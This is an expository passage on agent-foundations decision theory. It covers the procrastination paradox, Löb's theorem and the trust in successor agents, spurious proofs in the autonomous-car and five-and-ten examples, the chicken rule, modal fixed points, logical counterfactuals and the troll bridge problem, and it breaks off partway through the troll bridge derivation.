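A different puzzle sometimes goes by the same name. In it, pressing the button after t steps yields t units of utility, so waiting one more step always yields more and there is no best time to press. The difficulty comes from the unlimited reward and does not involve trust in proofs.

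### The argument in formal terms

Fallenstein and Soares formalise the argument in their suggester-verifier model, where the agent departs from a default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. There is only one possible observation, so the notation can omit it. The agent has two actions, press and wait, and the default is to press. Let V(a) be the expected utility of action a, and let d be the action the agent's code selects. Pressing has utility 1, so V(press) = 1. Waiting leaves the agent with the same choice, so V(wait) = V(d).

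The agent and its successor reason in the same theory T, which includes the trust axiom □φ → φ for every sentence φ, with the box referring to T itself. T then proves each of these lines:

1. V(wait) = V(d), because waiting leads back to the same choice.
2. d = press, or □(V(wait) ≥ 1), from the agent's code.
3. d = press → V(wait) = 1, from line 1 and V(press) = 1.
4. □(V(wait) ≥ 1) → V(wait) ≥ 1, from the trust axiom.
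5. V(wait) ≥ 1, from lines 2, 3 and 4.

Line 5 is the theorem the agent needs before it may wait. If the suggester returns this proof, the verifier accepts it and the agent waits. The same happens at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and line 5 is false.

Line 4 is the first false line, because its if-clause is true and its conclusion is false. Line 1 is true because both sides are 0, line 2 because the proof exists, and line 3 because its if-clause is false. Line 1 could not have prevented the error, because when d is "wait" it reduces to V(wait) = V(wait). This is how the missing base case appears in the formal version.

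The example also shows directly that T is inconsistent. T can prove, by working through the agent's code, that the agent waits at this step. It can then prove by induction that the agent waits at every step, since nothing changes between steps. So T proves that the agent never presses the button, which contradicts line 5.

### The same argument with consistent theories

An inconsistent theory proves that waiting is safe because it proves everything, but the argument also works against some consistent theories. Yudkowsky had already used a version of it in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note that MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) announced among the results of a December workshop. He used it against an attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle with an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each theory includes the soundness schema for the next. None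 of these theories has its own soundness as an axiom.

Suppose the agent at step n reasons in Tₙ. Let Eₙ be the sentence "an agent presses the button at step n or later". The agent at step n waits if it has proved Eₙ₊₁ in Tₙ, and otherwise it presses. Tₙ proves these lines:

1. The agent at step n+1 presses, or □ₙ₊₁Eₙ₊₂, from that agent's code.
2. □ₙ₊₁Eₙ₊₂ → Eₙ₊₂, from the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.
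3. Eₙ₊₁, from lines 1 and 2, because a press at step n+1 or at any later step makes it true.

If each agent finds this short proof, they all wait, and every theory in the sequence has proved something false. Yet the theories can all be consistent. Tₙ can prove that the agent at any particular step k waits, but it does not prove that every agent waits. The theory with the added axiom "the lamp lights at some step" is consistent in the same way.

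Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed a sequence of this kind. Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that the theories in their sequence are consistent but unsound. So consistency is not enough to make an agent's trust in its successors safe. The version by Fallenstein and Soares is simpler because it needs only one theory and one unchanging agent, but it tests a theory that Gödel's theorem already rules out.

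### Why an ordinary theory presses the button

If the agent reasons in ZFC without the trust axiom, line 4 of the first proof is unavailable. The agent has no proof that waiting is good enough, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The agent cannot put off its task because it cannot trust its successor.

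If ZFC is sound, no suggester can make this agent wait. Suppose the suggester returned a valid proof that waiting is worth at least 1. The agent is the same at every step, so it would find the same proof each time and never press the button. The theorem would then be false, which contradicts the soundness of ZFC.

ZFC also proves that waiting would do this agent no harm. The proof traces the agent's code and shows that it would press at the next step, so V(wait) = 1. But the agent's suggester does not return this proof. A suggester that returned such a proof about its own agent would belong to a different agent, one that never presses, and V(wait) = 1 would be false for that agent.

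The protection depends partly on the default action. If the default were to wait, the agent would need a proof before pressing. That proof is easy because no outcome is worth more than 1 and pressing is worth exactly 1, but an agent whose suggester missed the proof would wait forever.

The obstacle also blocks some delays that the agent needs. Suppose the button is out of reach, and the agent must first replace itself with a successor that has a longer arm and also acts on proofs in ZFC. If the agent cannot predict the successor's actions in detail, it may be unable to approve the replacement, and then it never achieves its goal.

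### Deadlines

A deadline supplies the missing base case. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 only if the agent does it by step 100. If the agent reaches step 100 without having pressed, it can calculate that waiting is worth 0. If its theory is consistent, it cannot also prove that waiting is worth 1, so it presses. At step 99 the agent can correctly conclude that waiting is safe, because it will press at step 100. The same holds at each earlier step, so the agent may wait for 99 steps, but it will press by step 100.

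The deadline helps when each agent reasons in a consistent theory, even if the theory is unsound. It does not help an agent whose theory includes the trust axiom about itself, because that theory is inconsistent and so also proves that waiting at step 100 is worth 1.

Any risk or loss of value from delay has a similar effect. If there is a 1% chance that the successor will fail to run, and failure is worth 0, waiting is worth at most 0.99. If each step of delay halves the value of pressing, waiting is worth at most 0.5. In either case pressing now is worth 1, so a consistent theory cannot prove that waiting is as good.

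One participant in the discussion under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem unlikely and many methods of reasoning fail on them. Another answer was that a person sees at once that the agent has to press the button now, even if time is infinite, so the formal model has failed to capture something about human reasoning.

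The objection is fair if every goal has a deadline, because this kind of mistake then doesn't occur in a consistent theory. But some goals have no natural deadline, and adding one changes what the agent wants. An agent with a deadline at step 100 sees no value in pressing at step 101. Discounting, which gives later events less weight, also has a drawback. The same discussion raised the question of whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually ends could ever be almost as good as one that continues indefinitely, and an agent that discounts the future has to accept that it could.

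### "Eventually" and "never"

Some goals without a deadline do not lead to the paradox. It matters whether a finite check could reveal a failure. In the table, the agent's world follows known laws that a computer can simulate, and the theory includes those laws.

| Claim | What would show that it is false | Can a consistent theory prove it when it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent presses the button by step 100 | A check of the first 100 steps | No |
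| The agent never presses the button | One step at which it presses | No |
| The agent presses the button at some step | No finite check | Yes |

Suppose a theory proves that the agent never presses the button, but the agent presses it at step 5,000. The theory can also prove that this happens, by applying the world's laws for 5,000 steps, so the theory is inconsistent. A consistent theory is therefore right whenever it proves a "never" claim of this kind. If it proves that the agent will eventually press the button and the agent never does, no single step contradicts the theorem, because the agent might still press the button later.

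Fallenstein uses this difference to reduce how much a parent must assume about its successor. His example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", provided a computer can check whether the world has survived up to any given time. Suppose the successor proves that if it performs action b, the world is never destroyed. The parent can argue as follows:

1. If the successor performed b and the world were destroyed at some time t, a finite calculation would prove this.
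2. The successor's theory is strong enough to include that calculation, so it would prove a contradiction.
3. The successor's theory is consistent.
4. So if the successor performs b, the world is never destroyed.

The parent needs to assume only that the successor's theory is consistent. This is a much weaker assumption than the whole soundness schema. The parent and successor still cannot reason in the same theory, because no consistent theory proves its own consistency. But Fallenstein constructs an infinite sequence of sound theories that each prove the next one consistent, so agents with "never" goals can keep approving successors indefinitely.

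For "eventually" goals, a computer cannot list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next. If one could, the agents in Yudkowsky's argument would all put off pressing the button, even though their theories would prove that one of them presses it. The same delay is harmless for a "never" goal, such as never pressing a self-destruct button, because an agent that puts off pressing it forever succeeds.

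Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting can turn a comparison of total rewards into a claim that something never happens. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After three steps, a plan can gain at most another 1/8. Plan A is at least as good as plan B exactly when, for every pair of times s and t, A's discounted reward up to s plus the most it could gain after s is at least B's discounted reward up to t. If a computer can work out the rewards and weights, each comparison is a finite calculation, and the claim that A is at least as good becomes the claim that no comparison ever fails. An agent can therefore use a sequence of theories like Fallenstein's to trust its successors' proofs about discounted totals.

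### The button as a test

Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring back the procrastination paradox. Anyone who proposes a way for agents to trust their successors therefore has to work out what such an agent does with the button when there is no deadline and waiting carries no penalty. Pressing the button is not enough for the proposal to succeed, since an agent that reasons in ZFC presses it but cannot give a general argument for trusting a successor that also reasons in ZFC.

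The test also applies to proposals that do not use formal proofs, because the informal argument requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early system based on probabilities fails in almost the same way. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* applies the test to reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the same device. Such an oracle has to give probability 1 to the claim that the present agent or a later one presses the button, but it may also give each agent probability 0 of pressing it.

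## Two routes to a destination: causation written as material implication

The agents at the button never press it, because their theories prove something false. An agent can also choose badly when everything its theory proves is true. Alex Flint's 2021 example is an autonomous car that picks its route by searching for proofs. The car's map and its description of its own program are accurate, and it reasons correctly, but it may still take the slower of two routes.

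### How the car chooses

FAST would get the car to its destination at 1pm and SLOW would get it there at 2pm. The car's goal is to arrive as early as possible. Its program has four steps:

1. List every sentence of the form "if the car takes FAST, it arrives at x, and if the car takes SLOW, it arrives at y", where x and y can each be 1pm, 2pm or 3pm. There are nine of them.
2. Shuffle the list.
3. Go through the sentences in order and search for a proof of each, up to a length of one million characters.
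4. As soon as the search finds a proof, stop and take the route with the earlier time in the proved sentence.

The car's axioms describe the roads, the car's program and the order of the shuffled list. The road axioms are enough to prove one of the nine sentences, the one that gives 1pm for FAST and 2pm for SLOW. If that sentence comes first, the car takes FAST.

Calculating and comparing the two arrival times would be simpler, but Flint suggests that the designers may have wanted the car to consider its own program as well as the roads. For example, a car that turns left quickly and right slowly should prefer a route with few right turns. A car that can reason about its own code could discover this without a special rule.

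### A proof that favours the slower route

Suppose the first sentence on the list gives 3pm for FAST and 2pm for SLOW. Let "FAST" stand for "the car takes FAST" and "3pm" for "the car arrives at 3pm", and similarly for the others. The sentence, P, is then

(FAST → 3pm) and (SLOW → 2pm)

Leave aside the limit on the length of proofs for now. The car's theory T proves each of these lines:

1. □P → SLOW, because the program would find the proof and take the route with the earlier time.
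2. □P → 2pm, from line 1 and the map.
3. □P → (SLOW → 2pm), from line 2.
4. □P → ¬FAST, from line 1, because the car takes only one route.
5. □P → (FAST → 3pm), from line 4.
6. □P → P, from lines 3 and 5.
7. P, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

So P has a proof. The search finds one, and the car takes SLOW and arrives at 2pm.

Lines 3 and 5 depend on the arrow being material implication. Line 3 uses the rule that an implication is true whenever its conclusion is true. By the same rule, T could derive □P → (FAST → 2pm) from line 2, although FAST does not get the car to the destination at 2pm. Line 3 is harmless because SLOW does get the car there at 2pm, and SLOW → 2pm follows directly from the map.

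The problem comes from line 5, which uses the rule that an implication is true whenever its if-clause is false. Once the car has ruled out FAST, it can prove that taking FAST implies any arrival time. The derivation never uses the map to work out how long FAST would take.

One reader of Flint's example objected that the car has shown only that P holds if it takes SLOW, and has proved neither P nor SLOW. That is correct through line 6, where the argument still assumes that P has a proof. Löb's theorem removes that assumption at line 7. The theorem was an obstacle in the successor problem because the parent could not prove the instances of □φ → φ that it needed. The car can prove its instance because a proof of P would make it act in a way that makes P true.

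P is true. The car does not take FAST, so FAST → 3pm holds vacuously, and it takes SLOW and arrives at 2pm, so SLOW → 2pm holds too. T also proves FAST → 1pm from the map. This does not contradict FAST → 3pm, because the two implications together imply only that the car does not take FAST. The proof of P is therefore a spurious proof, and it can occur in a sound theory.

### The nine sentences

We can test each of the nine sentences with the same reasoning. We assume that the sentence φ comes first and has a proof, work out which route the car takes and when it arrives, and check whether φ is then true. If it is, T proves □φ → φ, and so T proves φ by Löb's theorem.

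| Time for FAST | Time for SLOW | Route the car takes | Actual arrival | Is the sentence then true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1pm | 2pm | FAST | 1pm | Yes |
| 1pm | 3pm | FAST | 1pm | Yes |
| 2pm | 3pm | FAST | 1pm | No |
| 2pm | 1pm | SLOW | 2pm | No |
| 3pm | 1pm | SLOW | 2pm | No |
| 3pm | 2pm | SLOW | 2pm | Yes |
| 1pm | 1pm | Depends on the tie rule | 1pm or 2pm | Only if the car takes FAST |
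| 2pm | 2pm | Depends on the tie rule | 1pm or 2pm | Only if the car takes SLOW |
| 3pm | 3pm | Depends on the tie rule | 1pm or 2pm | No |

Löb's theorem makes three sentences provable whichever route the car takes in a tie. The first gives 1pm for FAST and 2pm for SLOW, which is accurate. The second gives 1pm for FAST and 3pm for SLOW. Its time for SLOW is wrong, but the car still takes the better route. Of the three, only P, which gives 3pm for FAST and 2pm for SLOW, does harm, because the passenger arrives an hour later than necessary. A fourth provable sentence depends on the tie rule. If the car takes FAST in a tie, this sentence gives 1pm for both routes and is harmless. If the car takes SLOW, it gives 2pm for both, and the passenger also arrives an hour later than necessary.

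For a sentence φ with "No" in the last column, T proves □φ → ¬φ. If T also proved φ, it would prove □φ and therefore ¬φ, making it inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of such a sentence when that sentence comes first, and the car moves on to the next one.

P can also cause harm when it is the second sentence the car tries to prove. Suppose the first sentence gives 2pm for FAST and 1pm for SLOW. If the car found a proof of that sentence, it would take SLOW, and P would be true. If it did not, it would go on to P, and the derivation would work as before. Since □P implies P in both cases, T proves □P → P.

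The argument is harder if the first sentence gives 2pm for FAST and 3pm for SLOW, because a proof of that sentence would send the car down FAST. T then has to prove that the first search fails. It can check every text of up to a million characters, but the resulting proof would be far longer than a million characters. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show that no shortcut works in every case. They consider a program that searches for a proof that it will take action D, takes action C if it finds one, and otherwise takes D. A sound theory has no such proof within the search's length limit, so the search fails and the program takes D. If the theory could always prove such a failure within that limit, it could also prove within the limit that the program takes D, and the search would have found that proof.

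### Five dollars or ten

The car example is a version of an older one, in which an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's formulation, the agent wants as much money as possible and keeps whichever bill it takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10.

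The harmful sentence here is "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". If this sentence had a proof, the agent would take the 5 and get 5, and the implication about the 10 would be true because its if-clause would be false. By Löb's theorem the sentence therefore has a proof, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the 5. The order of the sentences does not matter, because only a proof in favour of the 5 can change what the agent does.

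Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that this default is slightly rigged. They also consider an agent that tries short proofs before long ones and acts on the first proof it finds about both options. This agent takes the 10, because a very short proof shows that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If the agent's world is a more complicated program with the same results, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

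The same could happen to the car on busy roads. An accurate proof requires calculating the traffic on both routes, while the spurious proof requires only the traffic on SLOW. If the traffic on FAST is hard to calculate, the spurious proof may well be shorter.

Neither further thought nor experience corrects the mistake. An agent that always takes the 5 never sees what would happen if it took the 10, and everything it does see is consistent with the sentence it proved.

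The successor A0 also relies on a material implication, since it performs b only if it has proved b̄ → G. Here too, the implication is true for every action that A0 does not perform. If A0 writes 2 and 6 to the registers, "A0 writes 3 and 5 → the goal is achieved" is true, although that pair does not meet the goal. But when A0 performs b after proving b̄ → G in a sound theory, both b̄ and the implication are true, so G is true. A0 therefore cannot write 3 and 5 on the basis of such a proof. This makes the criterion safe for deciding whether an action is good enough, but the car compares two implications, one of which is always about a route it does not take.

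### What would happen on the other route

On the map, the causal claim that the car would arrive at 1pm if it took FAST is true even if the car takes SLOW. The claim that it would arrive at 3pm if it took FAST cannot also be true. Which of the corresponding material implications are true depends on the route the car actually takes. If the car takes FAST, only FAST → 1pm is true. If it takes SLOW, FAST → 1pm, FAST → 2pm and FAST → 3pm are all true.

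A designer could easily write a function that gives an arrival time for each route, 1pm for FAST and 2pm for SLOW, because the designer is outside the situation, as Alexei is outside his video game. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who does this has already solved most of the problem by dividing the world into an agent and an environment with a hole where the agent goes.

The car's axioms include its program and the order of its list, so they already determine which route it takes. If T proves SLOW, adding FAST as an axiom creates a contradiction, from which every arrival time can be proved.

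To find out what would happen on FAST, the car could remove the axioms about its own program and keep the ones about the roads. This works well enough for a car alone on the road. But suppose there is a second car with the same program and the same shuffled list, FAST jams if both cars take it, and both in fact take SLOW. If the first car removes only the axioms about itself, the second car still takes SLOW, so FAST would be clear. If the first car instead treats the two choices as one, because the same computation produces both, FAST would be jammed. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a question of where an agent draws the boundary around itself, which the laws of physics and the starting state do not determine.

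Probabilities do not automatically supply the causal claim either. The conditional probability of arriving at 3pm given FAST is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of FAST. If the car is certain that it will take SLOW, both of these probabilities are 0, so the conditional probability is undefined.

A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may not be useful. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it insane and cause it to do many other harmful things. Going right therefore looks terrible, and the agent keeps going left. Its estimate may be accurate for a damaged agent, but it needed to know what would happen if it went right with its circuits intact. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't rule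 out spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the two bills can still find a spurious proof that applies if it does face that choice.

People can have equally strange thoughts about options they reject. Someone who is sure to take the ten-dollar bill might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." This does no harm because the strange prediction is about the worse option, which the person was going to reject anyway. The formal agent, however, makes its strange prediction about the better option and rejects that option because of it.

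### A search limited to a million characters

Readers of Flint's example also objected to details of the car's program. One thought the car was caught in an endless recursion because it decides by reasoning about its own decision. Flint replied that the search is an ordinary loop. The program checks one text after another to see whether it is a proof and never has to run a copy of itself.

Another reader found an error in the first version, where the car searched for a proof that a sentence was consistent with its model of the world instead of a proof of the sentence itself. That search would always have failed, because a consistent theory cannot prove that any sentence is consistent with it, since it would then prove its own consistency. Flint corrected the step, and the derivation above includes the correction.

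The same reader raised a second problem. Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but the car considers only proofs of up to a million characters. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k characters", so the subscript is now a length limit, not the name of a theory. The program guarantees only □ₖP → SLOW, because the car would never find a longer proof. Line 6 of the derivation then becomes □ₖP → P. The ordinary theorem does not apply to this line, because T can prove such an implication just by checking every text up to the limit, even if P has no proof.

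Andrew Critch proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, avoids the difficulty by considering a whole family of sentences φ[k], one for each limit k. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem has one main condition. For some number k₁, T must prove the single statement

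for every k > k₁, □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]

Then, for every k above some threshold k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols. T has to prove the condition for all these limits at once, so checking every text up to a single limit is not enough.

Critch's proof also makes four assumptions about the theory:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k symbols.
- It allows abbreviations for long expressions.
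- It can verify a proof of length n by means of a proof whose length is at most proportional to n.

The second assumption explains much of why the theorem works. A proof that covers every k has a fixed length, and applying it to one particular k adds little more than the symbols needed to write k, which for one million is only 20 binary digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it.

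Duclaux and colleagues proved the theorem for a specific theory, Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for actions, and checked the proof in the proof language Lean. They did not need to assume any of the four conditions. The first two hold for their theory, and their proof does not use the third. In place of the fourth, they proved that the work needed to verify a proof grows no faster than a degree-16 polynomial. This bound is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k.

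The car meets the main condition. Let P[k] be the sentence P for a car whose limit is k. Lines 1 to 6 are the same for every k, so T can prove them for all limits. If T also meets the conditions on the theory and P[k] comes first, then for every limit above some threshold the car finds a proof of P[k] and takes SLOW. Summarising the result in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that unlimited computing power is not the cause of such behaviour, and suspects that the behaviour could also appear in reasoning systems that do not use formal logic.

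Duclaux and colleagues use the bounded theorem to prove that another program makes much the same mistake as the car. The program plays a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. It searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and defects if it finds one. A proof would make the program defect, so the if-clause would be false and the implication true. For every opponent, even one that always cooperates, there is a limit above which the program finds the proof and defects. Research published in 2022 had given the opposite answer for an opponent that always cooperates, as one would expect if the implication were a causal claim.

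Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but do not calculate it, so the theorem does not show whether a million characters is enough for the car. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem finding an explicit threshold for two programs that each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. For the car, one could write out the spurious proof in full and count its characters. Until someone does, the reader's objection holds for the limit in Flint's example, but a large enough limit would produce the same mistake.

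## Proposed repairs to choice by proof, and the troll bridge problem

In the spurious proof, the car shows that it will not take FAST and then assigns that route a false arrival time. Proposed repairs either keep T from proving which route the car rejects, control which proofs the car finds first, or replace material implication with something closer to causation. Researchers developed several of these repairs for updateless decision theory, in which an agent works out what would follow if its program always responded in a certain way.

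### The chicken rule

The chicken rule tells an agent to take any action that it proves it will not take. Vladimir Nesov proposed it, and Vladimir Slepnev set out a full model in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. The agent is a program inside a larger program, the universe, and it has the source code of both. It chooses in three steps:

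1. If T proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. For each action, find a utility u such that T proves "the agent takes this action → the universe returns u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

Suppose the car follows this procedure and checks FAST first. If T proved ¬FAST, it would prove □¬FAST by D1. But from the car's program, T also proves □¬FAST → FAST, so it would prove FAST and be inconsistent. If T is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that the car rejects FAST, even if the car does.

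If T is sound, it cannot prove ¬SLOW, where SLOW is the action the car checks second, but consistency alone does not guarantee this. If T proved ¬SLOW, it would also prove FAST. It would prove □¬FAST as well, because otherwise the car would respond to the proof of ¬SLOW by taking SLOW. From □FAST and □¬FAST, T could derive □⊥, which states that T is inconsistent. That statement is false if T is consistent, so a sound T could not prove it, although a T that was merely consistent could. Slepnev's post at first overlooked this difference, and a reader corrected it.

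The rule also reverses the argument for the harmful sentence P, which gives 3pm for FAST and 2pm for SLOW. If T proved P, it would also prove ¬FAST, because it proves FAST → 1pm from the map. The car would then take FAST and arrive at 1pm, which makes P false. T therefore proves □P → ¬P instead of □P → P, so a consistent T has no proof of P.

Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects the agent to take the second box alone. In Slepnev's program, the predictor runs the agent's code. T proves from the program of the universe that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If T is sound, the chicken rule ensures that it proves no other values, so the agent takes only the second box and gets the million. The example also shows why it is useful for an agent to reason through implications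 about its own program, since that is how it discovers that the prediction depends on its choice.

No computer can follow this rule, because knowing that T does not prove ¬FAST requires the result of an endless search. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program ever stops. Step 2 also fails if some action has no provable result, which often happens in games between players with different payoffs.

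Benson-Tilsen objects in *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the rule.

### The order and length of the search

Benson-Tilsen examined whether a well-chosen search order could prevent spurious proofs. The agent has an oracle and, for each action, a list of possible utilities. It goes through each list in order and records the first utility that T proves the action implies. If T proves that the agent does not take an action, T also proves that the action implies every utility on its list, so the agent records the first one. Otherwise it records the true utility.

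Suppose an agent is choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and the list for the ten begins with 0 while the list for the five begins with 5. If T proved that the agent rejects the ten, the agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and would therefore reject the ten. By Löb's theorem, T does prove that the agent rejects the ten, so the agent takes the five.

If both lists begin with 10 and ties go to the five, a proof that the agent rejects the five would make the agent record 10 for the five and take it. A consistent theory therefore has no such proof, so the agent records the five's true value, 5, and takes the ten.

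Benson-Tilsen proved that the only order that guarantees the best action, whatever the payoffs, puts the highest possible utility first on every list. But this order works like the chicken rule, because it gives the agent a reason to take any action it has proved it will not take. Controlling the order therefore builds the rule into the search and does not avoid the rule's drawbacks.

Limiting the length of proofs looks more practical, since an accurate implication often has a short proof. Slepnev had tried this earlier and found that nothing in the program of the universe determines the right limit. A reader suggested rejecting an implication if the quickest way to prove it is to refute its if-clause. Slepnev answered that someone could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, which would bring back the Löbian argument.

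Scott Garrabrant later conjectured that if φ → ψ has a much shorter proof than φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. Sam Eisenstat refuted this with an example that became the troll bridge problem. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* offered a new version of the conjecture, which Eisenstat also refuted. *Counterfactual Induction* still uses proof length to assign definite values to statements about impossible situations, but it has to generalise probability distributions to do so.

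### Agents as sentences of arithmetic

Slepnev, under the name cousin_it, described a more abstract kind of agent in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014). This agent is a sentence of arithmetic, A, and it "acts" if A is true. Another sentence, O, states that the desired outcome occurs. The agent satisfies

A ↔ □(A → O)

so it acts exactly when T proves that acting implies the outcome. O may itself depend on A. A sentence that satisfies such an equivalence is a modal fixed point. The provability logic GL determines it up to provable equivalence, as long as A appears only inside the box on the right.

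Let A be "the agent presses the button". Suppose first that the outcome occurs exactly when the agent presses, so O is equivalent to A. The implication A → A is a tautology, so T proves □(A → A) and therefore A. The agent presses the button and gets the outcome it wants.

Now suppose that the outcome occurs exactly when the agent does not press, so O is equivalent to ¬A. Since A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, the definition becomes A ↔ □¬A. If T proved ¬A, it would prove □¬A by D1 and hence A, so a consistent T does not prove ¬A. Therefore □¬A is false, and so is A. The agent does not press the button, and again gets the outcome it wants. In GL the solution is A ↔ □⊥, so the agent would press the button only if T were inconsistent.

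Slepnev calls this dependence of O on A logical causality. Neither sentence comes before the other in time, and both have fixed truth values, but whether A is true depends on what T proves about A's effect on O.

With several actions and outcomes, the agent finds every provable implication from an action to an outcome and takes the action paired with the best outcome. If T is sound, that outcome occurs, because the agent takes the action and the implication is true. Fallenstein pointed out in the discussion that the agent either gets the best outcome or proves no spurious implications, correcting Slepnev's claim that spurious implications would be unprovable in this design. For example, an agent that provably takes the ten-dollar bill can also prove that taking the five would yield ten dollars, but this does no harm because the agent already has the ten.

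Demski pointed out that the design contains a hidden chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it would not take an action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, and so would have a reason to take it. Like the rule, the design assumes that every action provably implies some outcome, and it may need an oracle to decide whether A is true. A program can search for proofs instead, with some caveats, and theorists can use GL to calculate what an ideal agent would do. Demski doubted that the method deserves the name "logical causality", because it covers only the agent's own actions and cannot handle a supposition such as "What if π = 3?"

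### Setting the action from outside

With a causal model, the car compares actions by intervention instead of material implication. To find out what would happen on FAST, it deletes the arrows leading into the variable for its route, sets that variable to FAST and follows the remaining arrows. The car's program no longer determines the route in the altered model, so supposing FAST creates no contradiction, and the map gives an arrival time of 1pm.

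In a deterministic world, an intervention breaks the laws at one point. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes an alternative that keeps the laws and changes the background conditions as little as possible. On that approach, if the car had taken FAST, something earlier would have been different, perhaps the car's program. Such reasoning helps diagnose why something happened, while an intervention isolates the action's effects.

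The difficulty is deciding where to intervene when the agent is itself a physical process. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem runs the agent's code once to fill the boxes and again to choose between them. If the agent intervenes only on the later run, the contents of the boxes stay fixed and taking both always adds $1,000. The agent therefore takes both, but gets only $1,000 because the predictor ran the same code. If it intervenes on both runs together, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly argues that changing the agent's present decision means changing its past self, and therefore also changing a predictor that the model included in the environment.

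As with the two cars that share a program, the agent would have to find every process in the world that depends on its decision.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) recommended research on logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a logical fact were different. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory uses them to intervene on the mathematical function that the agent's program computes, so all copies of the program change together. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate what would follow if a function gave an output other than its actual one.

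More recent work gives agents better ways to express these suppositions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the usual game-theoretic assumption that other agents' policies stay fixed when one agent considers changing its own. It explicitly encodes the possible links between agents' policies. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would gain by defecting if the other's choice stayed fixed. But its definition of equilibrium presupposes an agreed method for evaluating behaviour that the agents never carry out.

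*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) defines causation between events without using interventions. It builds on David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which "if p were true, q would be true" holds when q is true in the worlds most similar to ours where p is true. An embedded agent using this account would still have to decide whether a world where the predictor also changes is more similar to ours than one where it doesn't.

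Lewis's account has trouble with impossible suppositions, such as a program giving an output that contradicts its code, because it makes a conditional true whenever no possible world satisfies the "if" clause. Huang and Wen (2026) give two examples in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, while the claim that sick children in Afghanistan would then have been cured seems false. Lewis's account makes both true.

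Huang and Wen distinguish worlds that break metaphysical laws but still obey classical logic from worlds where classical logic fails. A selection function picks the worlds that count for each supposition, and in the stronger of their two systems it always picks at least one. "If the car took FAST, it would arrive at 3pm" could therefore be false even if taking FAST were impossible. But the logic constrains the selection function only in general ways, so it does not determine which arrival time the car should expect.

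### The troll bridge

The troll bridge problem tests whether an agent that uses the chicken rule can still be misled. Eisenstat found the mathematical problem, and Demski made it better known by presenting it as a story. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. If the agent crosses because its reasoning is inconsistent, a troll will destroy the bridge.

| What the agent does | Is T consistent? | Payoff |
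|---|---|---|
| Crosses | Yes | +10 |
| Crosses | No | −10 |
| Stays | Either | 0 |

Suppose T is in fact consistent, so crossing is safe. An agent that crossed without thinking would get 10. The proof-based agent knows that staying is worth 0, so it crosses if and only if T proves that crossing yields 10.

Let C be "the agent crosses", and let B be the sentence C → −10, where "−10" stands for "the payoff is −10". T proves each of these lines:

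1. C → □(C → +10), from the agent's criterion of action.
2. □(C → +10) → □C, because T can verify that the agent would act on the proof.
3. C → □C, from lines 1 and 2.
4. (□B and C) → □⊥, because T would prove C and also prove that C leads to both +10 and −10.
5. (□⊥ and C) → −10, from the troll's rule.
6. □B → B, from lines 4 and 5.
7. B, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

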